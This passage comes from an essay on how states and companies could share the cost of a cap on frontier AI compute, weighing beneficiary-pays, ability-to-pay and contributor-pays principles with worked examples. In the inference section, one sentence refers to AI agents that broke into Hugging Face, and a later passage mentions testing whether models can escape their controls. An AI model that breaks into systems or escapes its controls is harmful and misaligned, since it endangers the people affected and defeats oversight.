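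A charge on annual profits would take a large sum from Nvidia, which sells chips to AI developers, but nothing from OpenAI, one of the leading developers. CNBC reported that OpenAI took in about $13 billion in revenue in 2025 and still used up about $8 billion in cash. Developers spend much of their money on computing, and Nvidia kept about 56 cents of every dollar of its sales as profit in its last financial year.

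But a company can lose money while its owners get rich. In October 2025, current and former OpenAI employees sold $6.6 billion of shares at a $500 billion valuation. Nvidia's shares were worth about $420 billion when OpenAI released ChatGPT and about $4.5 trillion at the end of 2025. Regulators shouldn't add that increase to Nvidia's profits, because a share price is mostly an estimate of future profits, and a strict cap would prevent some of those profits.

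Some of this money went to countries with no frontier developer. Norway's state oil fund owns more than 1% of Nvidia, a stake worth over $45 billion at the end of 2025. Taiwan has gained from making the chips, and South Korea from making their memory. A list of the countries that gained most would therefore differ a good deal from a list of those that did most to create the risk.

Companies that adopt AI are harder to assess. A bank that uses it to answer letters may save $10 million a year, but if its competitors do the same, the banks will probably all cut their fees and pass most of the savings to customers. The bank's accounts may then show almost no gain.

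Users' gains don't appear in any accounts. In 2025, the economists Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson asked Americans how much money they would need to be paid to give up generative AI for a month. The average answer was $98. They multiplied this by twelve months and about 82 million users to get $97 billion a year. The main companies earned roughly $7 billion from these products in the United States in 2024.

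That estimate probably overstates how much users gained from the race. A student may ask for a lot of money to give up ChatGPT for a month because she would fall behind classmates who kept it, even if the whole class would do nearly as well without it. Slower development would also have produced useful chatbots eventually. And an hour saved on an essay can't be handed over, so collecting a share of that benefit would mean charging users money they may not have.

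### Benefits that nobody asked for

Most duties come from something a person did. *On Benefiting from Injustice* (Butt, 2007) gives the example of promising to trim somebody's hedge. The philosopher David Hume objected when a contractor repaired his house without his consent and sent him the bill. Hume argued that if the law allowed this, tradesmen could go around Edinburgh repairing whatever they liked and charging the owners.

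Hume seems right about tradesmen, but the contractor did the work and then demanded payment for it. The woman in Butt's example didn't arrange to lose £1,000, and the people AI endangers didn't arrange for Nvidia's shareholders to get rich, so charging those shareholders wouldn't encourage anyone to force benefits on strangers.

Page answers a similar objection, that people usually can't refuse inherited wealth and their ancestors didn't mean it to come with duties. He thinks fairness requires people who gain from past industrialisation to help manage the problems it caused. If they can't repay the people who made sacrifices for them, they can meet this duty by protecting others, including future generations.

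Most gains from AI were easier to refuse. Goodin and Pasternak, in *Intending to Benefit from Wrongdoing*, observe that philosophers on both sides have concentrated on people who could not have avoided benefiting. A venture capitalist who bought shares in a developer because she expected a race could have avoided it, but a teacher whose pension fund owns a little of every large American company would have found that much harder.

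Unterreiner, in *The Paradox of the Benefiting Samaritan*, suggests that how much of a gain a person must give up may depend on what they intended in acquiring and using it. On this view, the venture capitalist would owe a larger share of her gain than the teacher would of his. The teacher might owe very little if he opposed the race and voted for politicians who wanted to slow it.

Shares also change hands, and someone who bought Nvidia shares at the end of 2025 paid a price that already reflected the boom, so the seller got the profit from the earlier rise. Taking that amount from the buyer would leave him worse off than if the race had never happened, which goes beyond Butt's argument. Taxing investors' profits when they sell avoids this problem, as long as states introduce the tax before the early investors have sold.

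Butt discusses what a beneficiary ought to do, and he treats whether a state may tax beneficiaries as a separate question. A treaty would raise that second question because it would compel people to pay. But governments already tax windfalls without accusing anyone of wrongdoing, so the case for compulsion doesn't have to rest on the peacock hedge example.

### Where the money should go

Most defenders of the principle say that people who gain from an injustice owe something to its victims in particular. In *Benefiting from injustice and the common-source problem*, Duus-Otterström (2016) imagines that Ada steals $100 from Bob and gives it to Clare, who knows nothing about the theft. Someone else steals $100 from David. If Ada has disappeared and Clare has to give up the money, should it go to Bob or to David?

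Critics of the principle say that Clare might as well toss a coin, because Bob and David are equally badly off and neither is to blame. Duus-Otterström thinks Clare has an extra reason to choose Bob. For example, if Ada wanted to make Bob poorer and Clare richer, returning the money to Bob defeats Ada's plan. He accepts that this reason may be quite weak, and that Clare should help someone else first if that person's need is desperate.

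This dispute matters less for a catastrophe that hasn't happened. Everyone is exposed to the risk, including Nvidia's shareholders, so nobody can single out one group of victims to repay. The sensible use for the money is to reduce the danger for everyone.

### Better off than what?

How much Nvidia has gained depends on what it would have earned otherwise. Suppose it now earns $120 billion a year, but would have earned $60 billion if the industry had developed AI at a careful pace. Suppose also that, if American companies had been careful, Chinese companies would most likely have raced instead, and Nvidia would have earned $100 billion by selling to them.

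Caney uses the ordinary meaning of "benefit", which compares what happened with what would otherwise have happened. By this measure, Nvidia's gain is only $20 billion. Barry and Kirby describe another measure, from Butt's work, which compares the actual world with one in which the parties treated each other justly, however unlikely that was. By that measure, Nvidia's gain is $60 billion. Butt compares against a just world because the likely alternative can itself be unjust. For example, badly exploited workers may be better off than if they had no job, but nobody would say they benefit from their exploitation.

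Butt's measure suits AI better because a company can't reduce its measured gain by arguing that somebody else would have behaved just as badly. But somebody has to decide what a careful pace would have been. In the example, changing the $60 billion to $90 billion halves Nvidia's gain, and an accountant couldn't determine which figure is right.

Neither comparison deals well with people who would have done better without the injustice. Barry and Kirby cite white-owned businesses in South Africa that profited under apartheid but claimed they would have made more money without it. Even if that is true, it seems wrong that they should owe nothing. Barry and Kirby conclude that someone can also benefit from an injustice by receiving something good as a result of it, even if they would have been better off without it.

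OpenAI might use the same defence as those businesses, saying that the race forced it to spend more on chips and that a slower industry would have been more profitable. Under Barry and Kirby's reply, the customers, fame and investment that the race brought OpenAI would still count as benefits. But the reply shows only that OpenAI benefited, not how much it should pay.

### Is the principle needed at all?

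Heyward doubts that climate ethics needs the beneficiary-pays principle. She examines the roles philosophers have given it and argues that another principle could fill each one at least as well.

One reason to consider profit is to limit what ignorant emitters owe, as in Caney's proposal that they pay for the harm they did only up to the amount they gained. Heyward thinks someone who discovers that he has accidentally hurt a stranger should do what he reasonably can to help, without first working out whether he made a profit. She would therefore limit the payment by ability to pay instead. The need to limit what ignorant contributors owe hardly arises for frontier AI.

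Beneficiaries could also cover costs that the contributors can't. Christian Baatz, a climate ethicist, would call on beneficiaries only when the people who did the harm cannot fully repair it. Heyward objects that if beneficiaries are not entitled to their gains, they should give them up at once, even if the contributors can still pay. By her reasoning, a treaty that charged Nvidia's shareholders should charge them at the same time as the developers.

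Page makes beneficiary-pays the main principle, partly because it is so hard to trace one country's flood to another country's emissions. Heyward replies that Page changes what counts as the injury halfway through his argument. He counts only damage from the changing climate when he criticises contributor-pays, but includes the lost chance to industrialise without harming anyone when he defends beneficiary-pays. If that lost chance is the injury, emissions records show who took it, so the emitters can be made to pay.

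The same reply works for AI. If the injury is that the race left the world fewer years to prepare, those who raced are the obvious ones to bear the burden. Nvidia's profits may show that it had a motive to help them, but its sales to them are a better reason to make it share that burden. The contributor-pays principle may be enough to cover a supplier that knew what its chips were for.

Beneficiary-pays makes more difference for parties that contributed almost nothing to the risk. For example, two equally rich countries with no AI industry might each gain $40 billion, one by investing in chip makers that profited from the AI race and the other by investing in land before rents rose. Neither would owe anything under contributor-pays, and both would owe the same under ability-to-pay. The country that invested in chip makers would owe more than the other only under beneficiary-pays.

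Critics say it is unfair to ask the country with chip shares to pay more than the country with land, because both were just lucky. Barry and Kirby answer with the example of a law firm whose senior members make it harder for women to get promoted. Men promoted as a result owe those women something that equally lucky men elsewhere do not, even if the men themselves took no part in the discrimination. If the AI race was a comparable injustice, the country with chip shares should pay somewhat more. The example gives less support to this conclusion if the race was dangerous but not unjust.

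Heyward calls the principle's position "double or quits", meaning that it either has equal standing with the other principles or is probably unnecessary. She finds one case that only this principle can address, that of people who gain from the changed climate itself.

### When developers should receive money

Warming lengthens the growing season in parts of Canada and Russia and cuts heating bills in Britain. Economists call such effects positive externalities, meaning benefits that an activity brings to people who have no control over it. *What do climate change winners owe, and to whom?* (Mintz-Woo and Leroux, 2021) argues that some of the winners should pay the emitters for these benefits.

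They first divide each winner's gain into two parts. A winegrower whose old vines produce better grapes in warmer weather has a passive gain, which he did nothing to earn. A winegrower who plants a vineyard where grapes could not previously grow has an active gain, which she may keep. If *C* and *C′* are the old and new climates, *a* and *a′* are what the winner does in each, and π is the resulting profit, then

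total gain = [π(*a*, *C′*) − π(*a*, *C*)] + [π(*a′*, *C′*) − π(*a*, *C′*)].

The first bracket is the passive gain and the second is the active gain. Suppose a power company earned $10 million a year before the AI boom. Data centres push up the price of electricity, so it would now earn $14 million without changing anything. It builds a new plant and earns $22 million instead. Its total gain is $12 million, of which $4 million is passive and $8 million is active, so it would owe at most $4 million.

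Mintz-Woo and Leroux let people keep active gains partly because an ordinary beneficiary-pays rule would take away the profit from inventing things that help people cope with a hotter climate. The same reasoning protects a company that develops better defences against AI agents. It is a weak reason to protect Nvidia's profits, which are also mostly active, because selling more chips to frontier developers increases the danger. Whether an active gain deserves protection should depend on whether the activity behind it reduces or increases the danger.

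They call their rule "polluter pays, then receives". Suppose precautions against AI cost $30 billion and passive winners have gained $10 billion. The developers would pay the $30 billion and then receive $10 billion from the winners, so their net cost would be $20 billion. If the developers could afford only $25 billion, $5 billion of the winners' money would fill the gap and the developers would receive the other $5 billion. If they refused to pay, they would receive nothing, and all $10 billion would go towards the precautions.

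The reason to pay developers is to give them the right incentives. Suppose a training run would earn its developer $5 billion, bring outsiders $3 billion of benefits and expose them to $6 billion of risk. The world would be $2 billion better off with the run. If the developer had to pay for the risk but wasn't paid for the benefits, it would lose $1 billion and cancel the run. If it were also paid for the benefits, it would make $2 billion and go ahead.

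Now suppose the risk costs $10 billion, so the world would be $2 billion worse off. A developer that received credit for the benefits without paying for the risk would make $8 billion instead of $5 billion, and have even more reason to go ahead. This is why Mintz-Woo and Leroux insist that emitters compensate victims before receiving anything themselves.

Less of AI's benefit would count as a benefit to outsiders than developers might hope. ChatGPT's users chose to use it and often paid for it, so they aren't outsiders who happen to gain. Google DeepMind's free database of predicted protein structures is a better example, because it helps biologists who had no say in whether the company built it. But it would be odd to charge those biologists for something the company gave away. A public prize would reward the company without charging the biologists.

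Mintz-Woo and Leroux also assume that the original activity was permissible, and they find it plausible that society should give no incentive for plainly wrong activities. A developer therefore can't use their argument to claim a reward for reckless work. The argument fits future training runs that inspectors have approved much better than the AI race so far.

### Gains from the cap itself

Duus-Otterström points out that "benefits" from climate change could mean gains from the emissions, from governments' failure to stop them, or from the new climate. Different people would have to pay under each meaning. Nvidia and its shareholders profit mainly from the activity that created the risk, and the power company's passive gain is a side effect of that activity.

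Charging only for gains from governments' failure to regulate may be easier to defend. Suppose a developer avoided spending $2 billion on security and testing because the law didn't require it, leaving everyone else to bear the risk. That saving is a gain even if the developer lost $8 billion that year, because it would otherwise have lost $10 billion. This answers the objection that a company without profits has nothing to give up.

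A cap would create a different kind of gain by protecting people from the danger. A farmer in Malawi would gain as much from avoiding extinction as an engineer in San Francisco. If states paid for this protection in proportion to their populations, India, with nearly 18% of the world's people, would pay more than four times as much as the United States. Charging India on this basis would be like Hume's contractor billing Hume for mending a roof that the contractor had damaged.

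Dividing costs by how much protection each country receives makes more sense when nobody caused the danger. If an asteroid were heading for Earth, every country would have reason to help pay for deflecting it, though poor countries could reasonably ask to pay less. With frontier AI, the people who created the danger can pay first. The beneficiary-pays principle supports charging people for what they gained from the race, but not for being protected from the danger it created.

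A cap could also enrich companies that receive free permits or are shielded from competition. These gains would come from the treaty, so taking them back doesn't require showing that anyone profited from an injustice.

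## Should those most able to pay bear the cost, whatever they did?

Under the ability-to-pay principle, a rich country should help pay for precautions against AI even if it has neither trained a frontier model nor made much money from the race to build them. States that adopted the principle would need to know how much each party has, but not who started the race or who profited from it.

### Why the rich should pay more

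An old argument for the principle appeals to equal sacrifice. John Stuart Mill, the nineteenth-century philosopher and economist, thought that a fair tax takes the same amount of well-being from everybody. A dollar matters less to the rich, so they have to pay more to make the same sacrifice. How much more depends on how quickly the value of an extra dollar falls as people get richer.

Suppose that doubling a person's income halves what an extra dollar is worth to them. Well-being then rises with the logarithm of income, and a person with income *y* who pays a fraction *t* of it sacrifices

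ln(*y*) − ln(*y* − *ty*) = −ln(1 − *t*).

The result doesn't depend on income, so everyone should pay the same percentage. If doubling a person's income instead cuts the value of an extra dollar to a quarter, the rich should pay a higher percentage. Someone with $5,000 a year who pays 0.5% then makes the same sacrifice as someone with $60,000 who pays about 5.7%.

Another reason is to protect the poor. Even a small flat percentage can take money a family needs for food, so many supporters of the principle would exempt anyone below a minimum income.

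Urgency is also a reason for the rich to pay first. Precautions are needed before dangerous systems arrive, and a dispute about who contributed what could take years, whereas governments already publish income figures. But urgency doesn't show that the rich should bear the final cost, because they could recover the money from the developers later.

These reasons support different formulas. Suppose three countries with equal populations and average incomes of $60,000, $15,000 and $5,000 have to share a $40 billion bill.

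| Rule | $60,000 country | $15,000 country | $5,000 country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional to income | $30.0 billion | $7.5 billion | $2.5 billion |
| Progressive (income above $20,000 counts double) | $33.3 billion | $5.0 billion | $1.7 billion |
| Proportional to income above $7,500 | $35.0 billion | $5.0 billion | nothing |

Paul Baer and colleagues proposed the $7,500 threshold for climate costs in 2008. They applied it to individuals' incomes, not national averages, so that a rich minority in a poor country would count. Under their method, the poorest country in the example would pay something if any of its people earned more than $7,500.

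### Wealth with a bad history

Caney uses ability to pay only for what he calls the Remainder, the costs that contributors can't or shouldn't cover. He expects the rich to object that these costs are not their fault. He replies that somebody blameless will bear them whatever happens. If the rich don't pay, either the poor pay, or nobody does and the victims suffer the damage. The rich have the weakest complaint of the three groups because they can pay without giving up anything they reasonably need.

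A pure ability-to-pay principle would treat two equally rich people alike even if only one of them owed her fortune to pollution. Caney thinks that person should pay more because she has less reason to complain. Both can object that taxing them discourages others from creating wealth and restricts their freedom, but she can't add, as the other can, that she came by her money justly. Caney's argument applies even if she never polluted herself and inherited £200,000 from grandparents who did.

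The same reasoning applies to a fortune that came from the slave trade or stolen land. Caney therefore widens his rule so that anyone whose wealth arose unjustly must bear more of the cost, whether or not the injustice was related to the climate.

The narrower rule would suit an AI treaty better. Under it, a fund that made $100 billion by backing reckless developers would pay more than an equally large fund that made its money from supermarkets. Under the wider rule, negotiators would also have to examine what Britain gained from its empire, and the principle would lose its main practical advantage, which is that they can apply it without studying history. Even under the narrower rule, they would have to establish that the AI race wronged people.

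Caney gives no formula for how much more the tainted fund should pay, and his argument gives states no reason to count its wealth one and a half times rather than twice. At one and a half times, the two funds would split a $10 billion bill $6 billion to $4 billion, instead of equally.

### Letting culprits off and charging the innocent

The most obvious objection to charging by ability to pay is that it lets culprits off. A developer that took great risks and lost money would owe little, while a cautious country with large savings would owe a lot. Caney avoids most of this problem by charging contributors first. Under that order, the rich have much less to cover for frontier AI than for the climate, because most contributors to AI risk can still pay. If precautions cost $30 billion and $3 billion of that traces back to academics who had no warning, the developers would owe $27 billion and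 the rich would cover the remaining $3 billion.

The rich would bear a much larger share of the cost of a disaster as expensive as Covid-19 than of a smaller one, because no group of AI companies could pay for it all.

People who are rich and innocent may still ask why they should pay. Caney compares them to a diner whose neighbour at the table suddenly falls ill. The diner should help if he is well placed to, even though he didn't cause the illness. Caney adds that harming people is wrong largely because it stops them from pursuing their interests, and that anyone who cares about those interests has reason to protect them as well as to avoid damaging them. He limits the duty so that it is never too demanding.

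The comparison would change if someone at the table had poisoned the sick man. The other diners should still call an ambulance, but the poisoner should pay for it. Similarly, if Switzerland pays for inspections because the developers are slow to do so, it seems fair for the developers to pay Switzerland back. Switzerland would have less to complain about than a diner who paid for the ambulance, though, since the inspections protect the Swiss too.

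A more serious objection is that the principle weakens the incentive to avoid creating risk. Suppose a training run would earn a country $600 million but require $1 billion of extra precautions. Under contributor-pays, the country would pay the whole $1 billion, so it would cancel the run. Under ability-to-pay, a country with a quarter of the world's income would pay $250 million and leave $750 million to everyone else, so it would go ahead. Combining the two principles solves the problem only if contributors pay for the extra danger they cause and the rich pay for the rest.

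The principle could also discourage countries from getting rich, but this effect would be tiny, because a bill of $30 billion is about 0.03% of the world's yearly income.

Caney rejects using ability to pay to justify delaying action on climate change until people are richer. He argues that preventing the damage costs less than coping with it later, and that it is wrong to knowingly let people be harmed and plan to compensate them afterwards. Someone might make the same case for waiting on AI, because if AI makes the world much richer, people in 2040 will be better able to pay than people today. Caney's reply is even stronger here, because AI might leave nobody alive to compensate.

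He thinks even poor countries should avoid heavy emissions if they can develop without them at little cost. By the same reasoning, a poor country that hosts a large data centre should let inspectors in, provided someone else pays for the visit.

### Can wealth stand in for responsibility?

Some philosophers think that charging those most able to pay would make roughly the right parties pay, even for past actions. McLaughlin (2019), in *Climate Change Burden Sharing*, argues that the ability-to-pay principle is plausible in its own right and can also serve as a proxy for historical responsibility, by which McLaughlin means overuse of the planet's limited capacity to absorb emissions. McLaughlin would depart from the principle in special cases where it is unfair.

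A proxy for responsibility is useful when records are poor and it identifies roughly the right parties. Wealth is a fairly good proxy for carbon, because many of the countries that burned the most coal are rich today, but it is a poor one for AI. The United States has about a quarter of the world's income but received 72% of the AI compute supplied since 2022. If compute is even a rough guide to responsibility, dividing the burden by income would assign Americans little more than a third of their share. Europeans would make up much of the difference, because the European Union has nearly a fifth of the world's income and only a small part in frontier development.

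A proxy is also less necessary for AI, because there are few contributors and their training runs are recent. Applying McLaughlin's approach to frontier AI would require so many exceptions that measuring contributions directly would be simpler.

Another part of McLaughlin's account applies better to compute. McLaughlin holds that developed states commit a further injustice when they fail to do their share, because the failure expresses disrespect to people alive today. Likewise, a state that signed a compute treaty and then hid chips from inspectors would owe something for the evasion, on top of whatever it owed for being rich.

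### States that deny owing anything to foreigners

Caney's argument assumes that people have duties to strangers in other countries, which many voters and governments doubt. Kingston (2021), in *International Law as a Basis for a Feasible Ability-to-pay Principle*, asks whether those who doubt these duties could accept the principle anyway.

The usual version of the ability-to-pay principle is that states should share the burden of preventing a very bad outcome according to their means. Its defenders compare rich states to wealthy taxpayers, or to Caney's diner. Kingston expects sceptics to answer that states are not people, and that they compete with one another as diners do not. The public seems to agree with the sceptics. In an American survey that Kingston cites, 41% of respondents found it "very convincing" that spending tens of billions on other countries is irresponsible when the United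 States has severe problems of its own, while only 25% said the same of the case for helping. A study of several European countries found that people who worried more about inequality at home supported foreign aid less.

Kingston therefore proposes a version that applies only after states have agreed on a shared goal. Each state wants the goal but would prefer the others to pay for it, and a state that suspects it is being exploited may stop contributing. A fair division of the cost keeps the group together, and Kingston thinks ability to pay is the natural default where no better principle applies. A state can accept this reasoning purely out of self-interest.

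States have also shared costs by ability to pay before. They divide the United Nations budget mainly by national income, with shares capped at 22% for any one country and 0.01% for each of the least developed. In 1970 the General Assembly set a target for rich countries to give 0.7% of their national income in aid. Many states have fallen short of both commitments, which shows that governments accept the principle more readily than they pay.

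States have not yet agreed on a cap on AI compute. Once they have, they could use Kingston's version to divide the cost, but it doesn't give a reluctant state a reason to sign. It also stops applying to any state that leaves. In 2021 Kingston thought the danger of states leaving was small, partly because the first Trump administration had never signalled that it might leave the 1992 climate convention. In January 2026 President Trump announced that the United States would leave it.

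The agreed goal also limits what the rich have to pay for. Kingston concedes that states have promised to prevent dangerous warming but not to repair the damage it does, so his version doesn't make rich countries pay for that damage unless they caused it. By the same reasoning, if a compute treaty covered only chip inspections, rich signatories would owe nothing to the victims of an AI cyberattack they didn't cause. Poorer states that want such help should ask for it in the treaty.

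### What counts as ability

The political philosopher David Miller pointed out in 2001 that capacity covers both how well someone can do a job and how much of a burden it would be for them. The strongest swimmer on a beach may be the best person to rescue a drowning man but also be terrified of the current. With AI, the parties that could most easily afford precautions are often not the ones that could carry them out.

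If ability means national income, the United States would pay the most and China would come second. China's bill would fall sharply under a rule with an income threshold, because its average income is less than a fifth of America's. Rich countries that train no frontier models would pay a good deal for their size. Norway is the clearest case because its state fund is worth roughly $2 trillion. It would owe something under beneficiary-pays for the fund's gains on shares in Nvidia and similar companies, but ability-to-pay counts the whole fund, including the money from oil.

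Ability to pay could also mean having spare compute, which a party could give up without harming services people depend on. By this measure, the burden would again fall on the United States, especially the handful of American companies that own most of the world's AI compute. Norway would owe almost nothing. The United Arab Emirates might owe a lot, because it is building very large data centres.

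A country can have more total compute than another but less to spare. One with 100,000 chips that needs 90,000 has 10,000 to spare, while one with 50,000 that needs 20,000 has 30,000. If contributions were based on spare compute, every owner would have a reason to describe its chips as essential. Most spare compute belongs to companies that took part in the frontier AI race or supplied it, so this measure would place the burden on much the same parties as contributor-pays. The main exceptions would be recent buyers who had no part in frontier development. Spare compute would be most useful if owners contributed it directly, because independent researchers need chips to test advanced models.

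Skill is the scarcest kind of ability. Evaluators must determine whether a model can escape its controls or help someone build a weapon, and inspectors must verify that a data centre isn't running a forbidden training run. Britain has built one of the strongest government teams for testing models, although its companies hold little of the world's compute. Taiwan and the Netherlands understand how chips are made, which would help inspectors count them. Qatar could immediately pay for a hundred inspectors, but training them would take it more than a year. The leading developers probably have the most skill, but they can't be left to inspect themselves.

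A duty based on skill would place a larger burden on a state for having trained good inspectors. States can avoid this by assigning the work according to skill and dividing the cost according to income. Suppose an inspectorate costs $1 billion a year and Britain supplies $300 million worth of staff. Britain has a little over 3% of the world's income, so its fair payment would be about $30 million, and the other members would reimburse it for the remaining $270 million.

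### What governments and expert bodies have proposed

The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) explicitly proposes differentiated duties. The conference is an international organisation based in Beijing. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge led the work, and many contributors came from Chinese companies and institutes.

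The World Internet Conference recommends dividing responsibility according to each country's "development level, technological capacity, and governance foundation". All three concern what a country is able to do, so no country would bear more responsibility for having started the AI race or profited from it. As precedents, the proposal cites the climate principle of common but differentiated responsibilities and the World Trade Organization's special treatment of developing countries. The climate principle also allows for holding states responsible for past emissions, but the proposal adopts only the part about capacity.

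Conduct does matter in the proposal once rules exist. The conference calls for regular public assessments of how well countries comply, which would affect their reputations, partly to discourage them from withdrawing. It also makes the leading developers responsible for assessing the risks of frontier models. This duty could be justified by their skill or by the danger they are creating now, and the proposal doesn't specify which.

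It also doesn't rank its three criteria, which matters a great deal for China. China is a middle-income country with a moderate duty if judged by development level, but it is second only to the United States in technological capacity. The trade precedent won't settle this, because members of the World Trade Organization largely decide for themselves whether they are developing countries. In September 2025 China said it would not seek new special treatment in trade negotiations, while still calling itself a developing country.

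Much of the proposal concerns access to AI, not the cost of making it safe. The conference reports that Africa has less than 1% of the world's most powerful supercomputers and that, relative to income per person, chips there often cost 10 to 30 times as much as in developed countries. It recommends sharing technology, setting up development funds and forgiving some debt for countries that meet agreed targets. It also cites a count in which only 7 of the 193 UN members had joined all of seven major AI governance initiatives, and 118 had joined none. A country that had no say in the rules and has nobody trained to apply them can't do much to enforce a cap, so some of this help would pay for safety indirectly.

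The conference lists official statements with a similar emphasis. In 2024 the UN General Assembly passed a resolution on helping countries build AI capacity. The Secretary-General followed it with a report on voluntary financing for this, which treats the money as assistance from those who can afford it, not as a debt. In July 2025 the leaders of BRICS, which includes China and India, called for inclusive and fair AI governance. China published its own action plan the same month and proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization.

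Existing laws differentiate between companies by what they are doing now. The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, whether or not the developer is rich. A 2025 California law also takes ability to pay into account. It covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 FLOP, and it also requires those with over $500 million in yearly revenue to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. A company that trains no frontier models has no duties under the California law, however high its revenue.

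## What share would each party get under each principle?

To calculate each party's share of a compute cap, negotiators can look up income, population and profits fairly easily. But contribution to AI risk has no agreed unit, and the obvious ways to measure it produce quite different shares.

### Compute, models or danger

Training compute is the easiest measure to add up. Poleg's *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated* uses Epoch AI's list of notable models to total the estimated FLOP of each year's models by the developer's country. If a model has developers in several countries, its FLOP are split equally among them, so a joint British and American run of 10^26 FLOP adds 5 × 10^25 to each country's total. By this measure, the United States and China account for nearly all frontier training.

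The sum includes only models whose compute someone has estimated. A developer that reveals too little for an estimate adds nothing to its country's total, so a treaty that used this measure would have to make developers report their training runs.

Counting only training compute also leaves out inference, which can use just as much. Bornstein and Bedi estimate that OpenAI uses around 10^27 FLOP a year to answer users' prompts, about as much as they expect the largest training runs to use soon. Whether inference should count depends on how much danger it adds. Answering homework questions adds little, but the agents that broke into Hugging Face had already been trained, so the compute they used was inference.

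Counting models is simpler still. Our World in Data's *Cumulative number of large-scale AI systems by country since 2019* (2026) includes any model trained with more than 10^23 FLOP, which costs hundreds of thousands of dollars or more. Epoch AI reports that developers in the United States made over half of the known large-scale models and developers in China made a quarter. The European Union has 45 models and the United Kingdom has 42.

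A count of models gives a small model the same weight as a huge one. Suppose one company trains a single model with 10^26 FLOP and another trains ten models with 10^23 each. The second company made 91% of the models with about 1% of the compute. A count also depends on who compiles the list. *Number of notable AI models by select geographic areas, 2024* (Bett, 2025) lists 40 "notable" models released by American developers in 2024 and 15 by Chinese developers, a wider gap than between "over half" and "a quarter".

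Counting only the most capable models removes China from the list. Epoch AI finds that every model at the frontier of its capabilities index since 2023 came from the United States, while Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. This measure fits the idea that the leaders set the pace, but ignores the pressure a close follower puts on them.

Negotiators really want to measure danger, so they might multiply each training run's compute by a weight for how dangerous it was. There is no agreed way to set the weights, but they could borrow the permit numbers from the World Economic Forum scheme, which are 80 for a careful developer and 150 for a careless one. If both trained with the same compute, the careful developer would be responsible for 35% of the risk and the careless one for 65%.

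Contributions could also be weighted by how close each model is to the frontier. Suppose American developers used 75 units and Chinese developers 25, and a model's weight halves for every six months it trails the leader. If the Chinese models trail by seven months, their 25 units count as about 11, and the American share of the contribution rises from 75% to 87%. But a model seven months behind the leader in 2026 would count less than half as much per unit as the best model of 2024, even though it is probably more dangerous. A weight based on what a model can do would avoid that mistake, but evaluators would have to test old models that their developers may have deleted.

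### Headquarters, data centres and customers

Suppose a Chinese company rents 10,000 chips in Malaysia from an American cloud provider. The chips would count as American by owner, Malaysian by location and Chinese by customer. American export rules generally allow such rentals, and Epoch AI leaves them out of its estimates of smuggled compute. These rentals are one reason China's share depends so much on how it is counted.

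Figures for China are also less reliable than those for the United States. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats data on Chinese AI clusters as a lower bound because researchers can verify only some of the clusters. Epoch AI's March 2025 figures put 75% of AI supercomputer performance in the United States and 15% in China, but they covered only 10–20% of the world total.

A company could owe a lot or very little depending on whether compute is counted by owner or by user. Google alone holds about a quarter of the world's AI compute, according to *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026). If contributors had to pay $30 billion in proportion to the chips they own, Google would owe about $7.5 billion. OpenAI and Anthropic would owe very little because, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, most frontier developers don't own the chips they use. A count by owner would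 assign Amazon the cluster it built for Anthropic in Indiana, which appears to have more computing power than all of Europe's major publicly reported AI data centres combined.

The location of training is a poor guide to responsibility and is easy to manipulate. If an American developer moved its training to the United Arab Emirates, the Emirati total would rise even though the developer still made the same decisions in San Francisco. The location of the developer's headquarters is a better guide, since the developer chooses what to train and how carefully. But a company can move its head office, and some companies are hard to assign to one country. Google DeepMind, for example, has its head office in London, but its parent company is based in California.

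Negotiators could go further and attribute compute to the people who use the finished models. An Indian student's prompts would then count towards India's total, even if the model came from California and ran in Texas. *The effects of fair allocation principles on energy system model designs* (2024) notes that climate negotiators, who face the same choice, normally count emissions by production. The case for counting by production is stronger for AI, because a student who asks for help with an essay has no influence over how the developer trains its next model.

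### When the count begins

The start date makes a large difference for carbon. In 2008 Page cited estimates that developed countries then produced at least 60% of greenhouse emissions, but had produced about 75% of all the carbon dioxide people emitted between 1750 and 2005. Starting in 1990 also helps Russia, whose emissions fell sharply when the Soviet economy collapsed, and hurts countries that industrialised late.

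For AI compute the difference is small, because most of the chips are new. The American share is 72% of the compute supplied since 2022, about 75% of that supplied since January 2025, and 78% of that supplied since January 2026. The five largest American owners had 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025 and, if the stock grew at the rate Stanford HAI reports, about 72% of what was added after early 2024.

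A count of models is more sensitive to the start date, since a small model from 2021 counts as much as a large one from 2026. China's proportion of large-scale models has been growing, so a later start date would increase its share of the contribution. If states counted compute by location, a later date would increase America's share instead. Each government will therefore probably argue for the combination of unit and date that suits it.

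Frontier AI is young enough that records exist from its beginning, so negotiators could consider its whole history if they chose to. By contrast, *Multiscale Orientation Values for Biodiversity, Climate and Water* (2024), which divides environmental budgets among countries, leaves out historical responsibility partly because most of the data it needs begin in 1995.

### Four parties and a cap of 100

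An invented example shows how the percentages turn into shares. Four parties use 160 units of compute between them and agree to a cap of 100, so they have to cut 60. Two of them, the leader and the challenger, build frontier AI. The third, a rich non-developer, supplies some money and chip parts, and the fourth, a populous poor state, contributes very little.

| | Leader | Challenger | Rich non-developer | Populous poor state |
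|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present use (units) | 110 | 35 | 12 | 3 |
| Share of contribution | 70% | 22% | 7% | 1% |
| Share of benefit | 60% | 20% | 15% | 5% |
| Share of income | 35% | 25% | 33% | 7% |
| Share of population | 5% | 20% | 15% | 60% |

Each party's allocation is

allocation = present use − (its percentage × 60).

Under contributor-pays, for example, the leader bears 70% of the cut, or 42 units, and keeps 68. The table compares the results with grandfathering, under which everyone gives up the same fraction of what they use.

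| Rule for sharing the cut | Leader | Challenger | Rich non-developer | Populous poor state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grandfathering | 68.75 | 21.9 | 7.5 | 1.9 |
| By contribution | 68 | 21.8 | 7.8 | 2.4 |
| By benefit | 74 | 23 | 3 | 0 |
| By income | 89 | 20 | −7.8 | −1.2 |

Contributor-pays turns out to be almost the same as grandfathering. The leader loses less than one unit by being held responsible. The reason is simple, because a party's loss compared with grandfathering is

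loss = 60 × (share of contribution − share of present use).

The leader caused 70% of the risk and uses 68.75% of the compute, so its loss is 60 × 1.25%, or 0.75 units. Any measure of contribution that closely follows present compute will give a similarly small loss. Supporters of smaller shares for the leaders need evidence that the leaders contributed much more to the risk than their present compute suggests.

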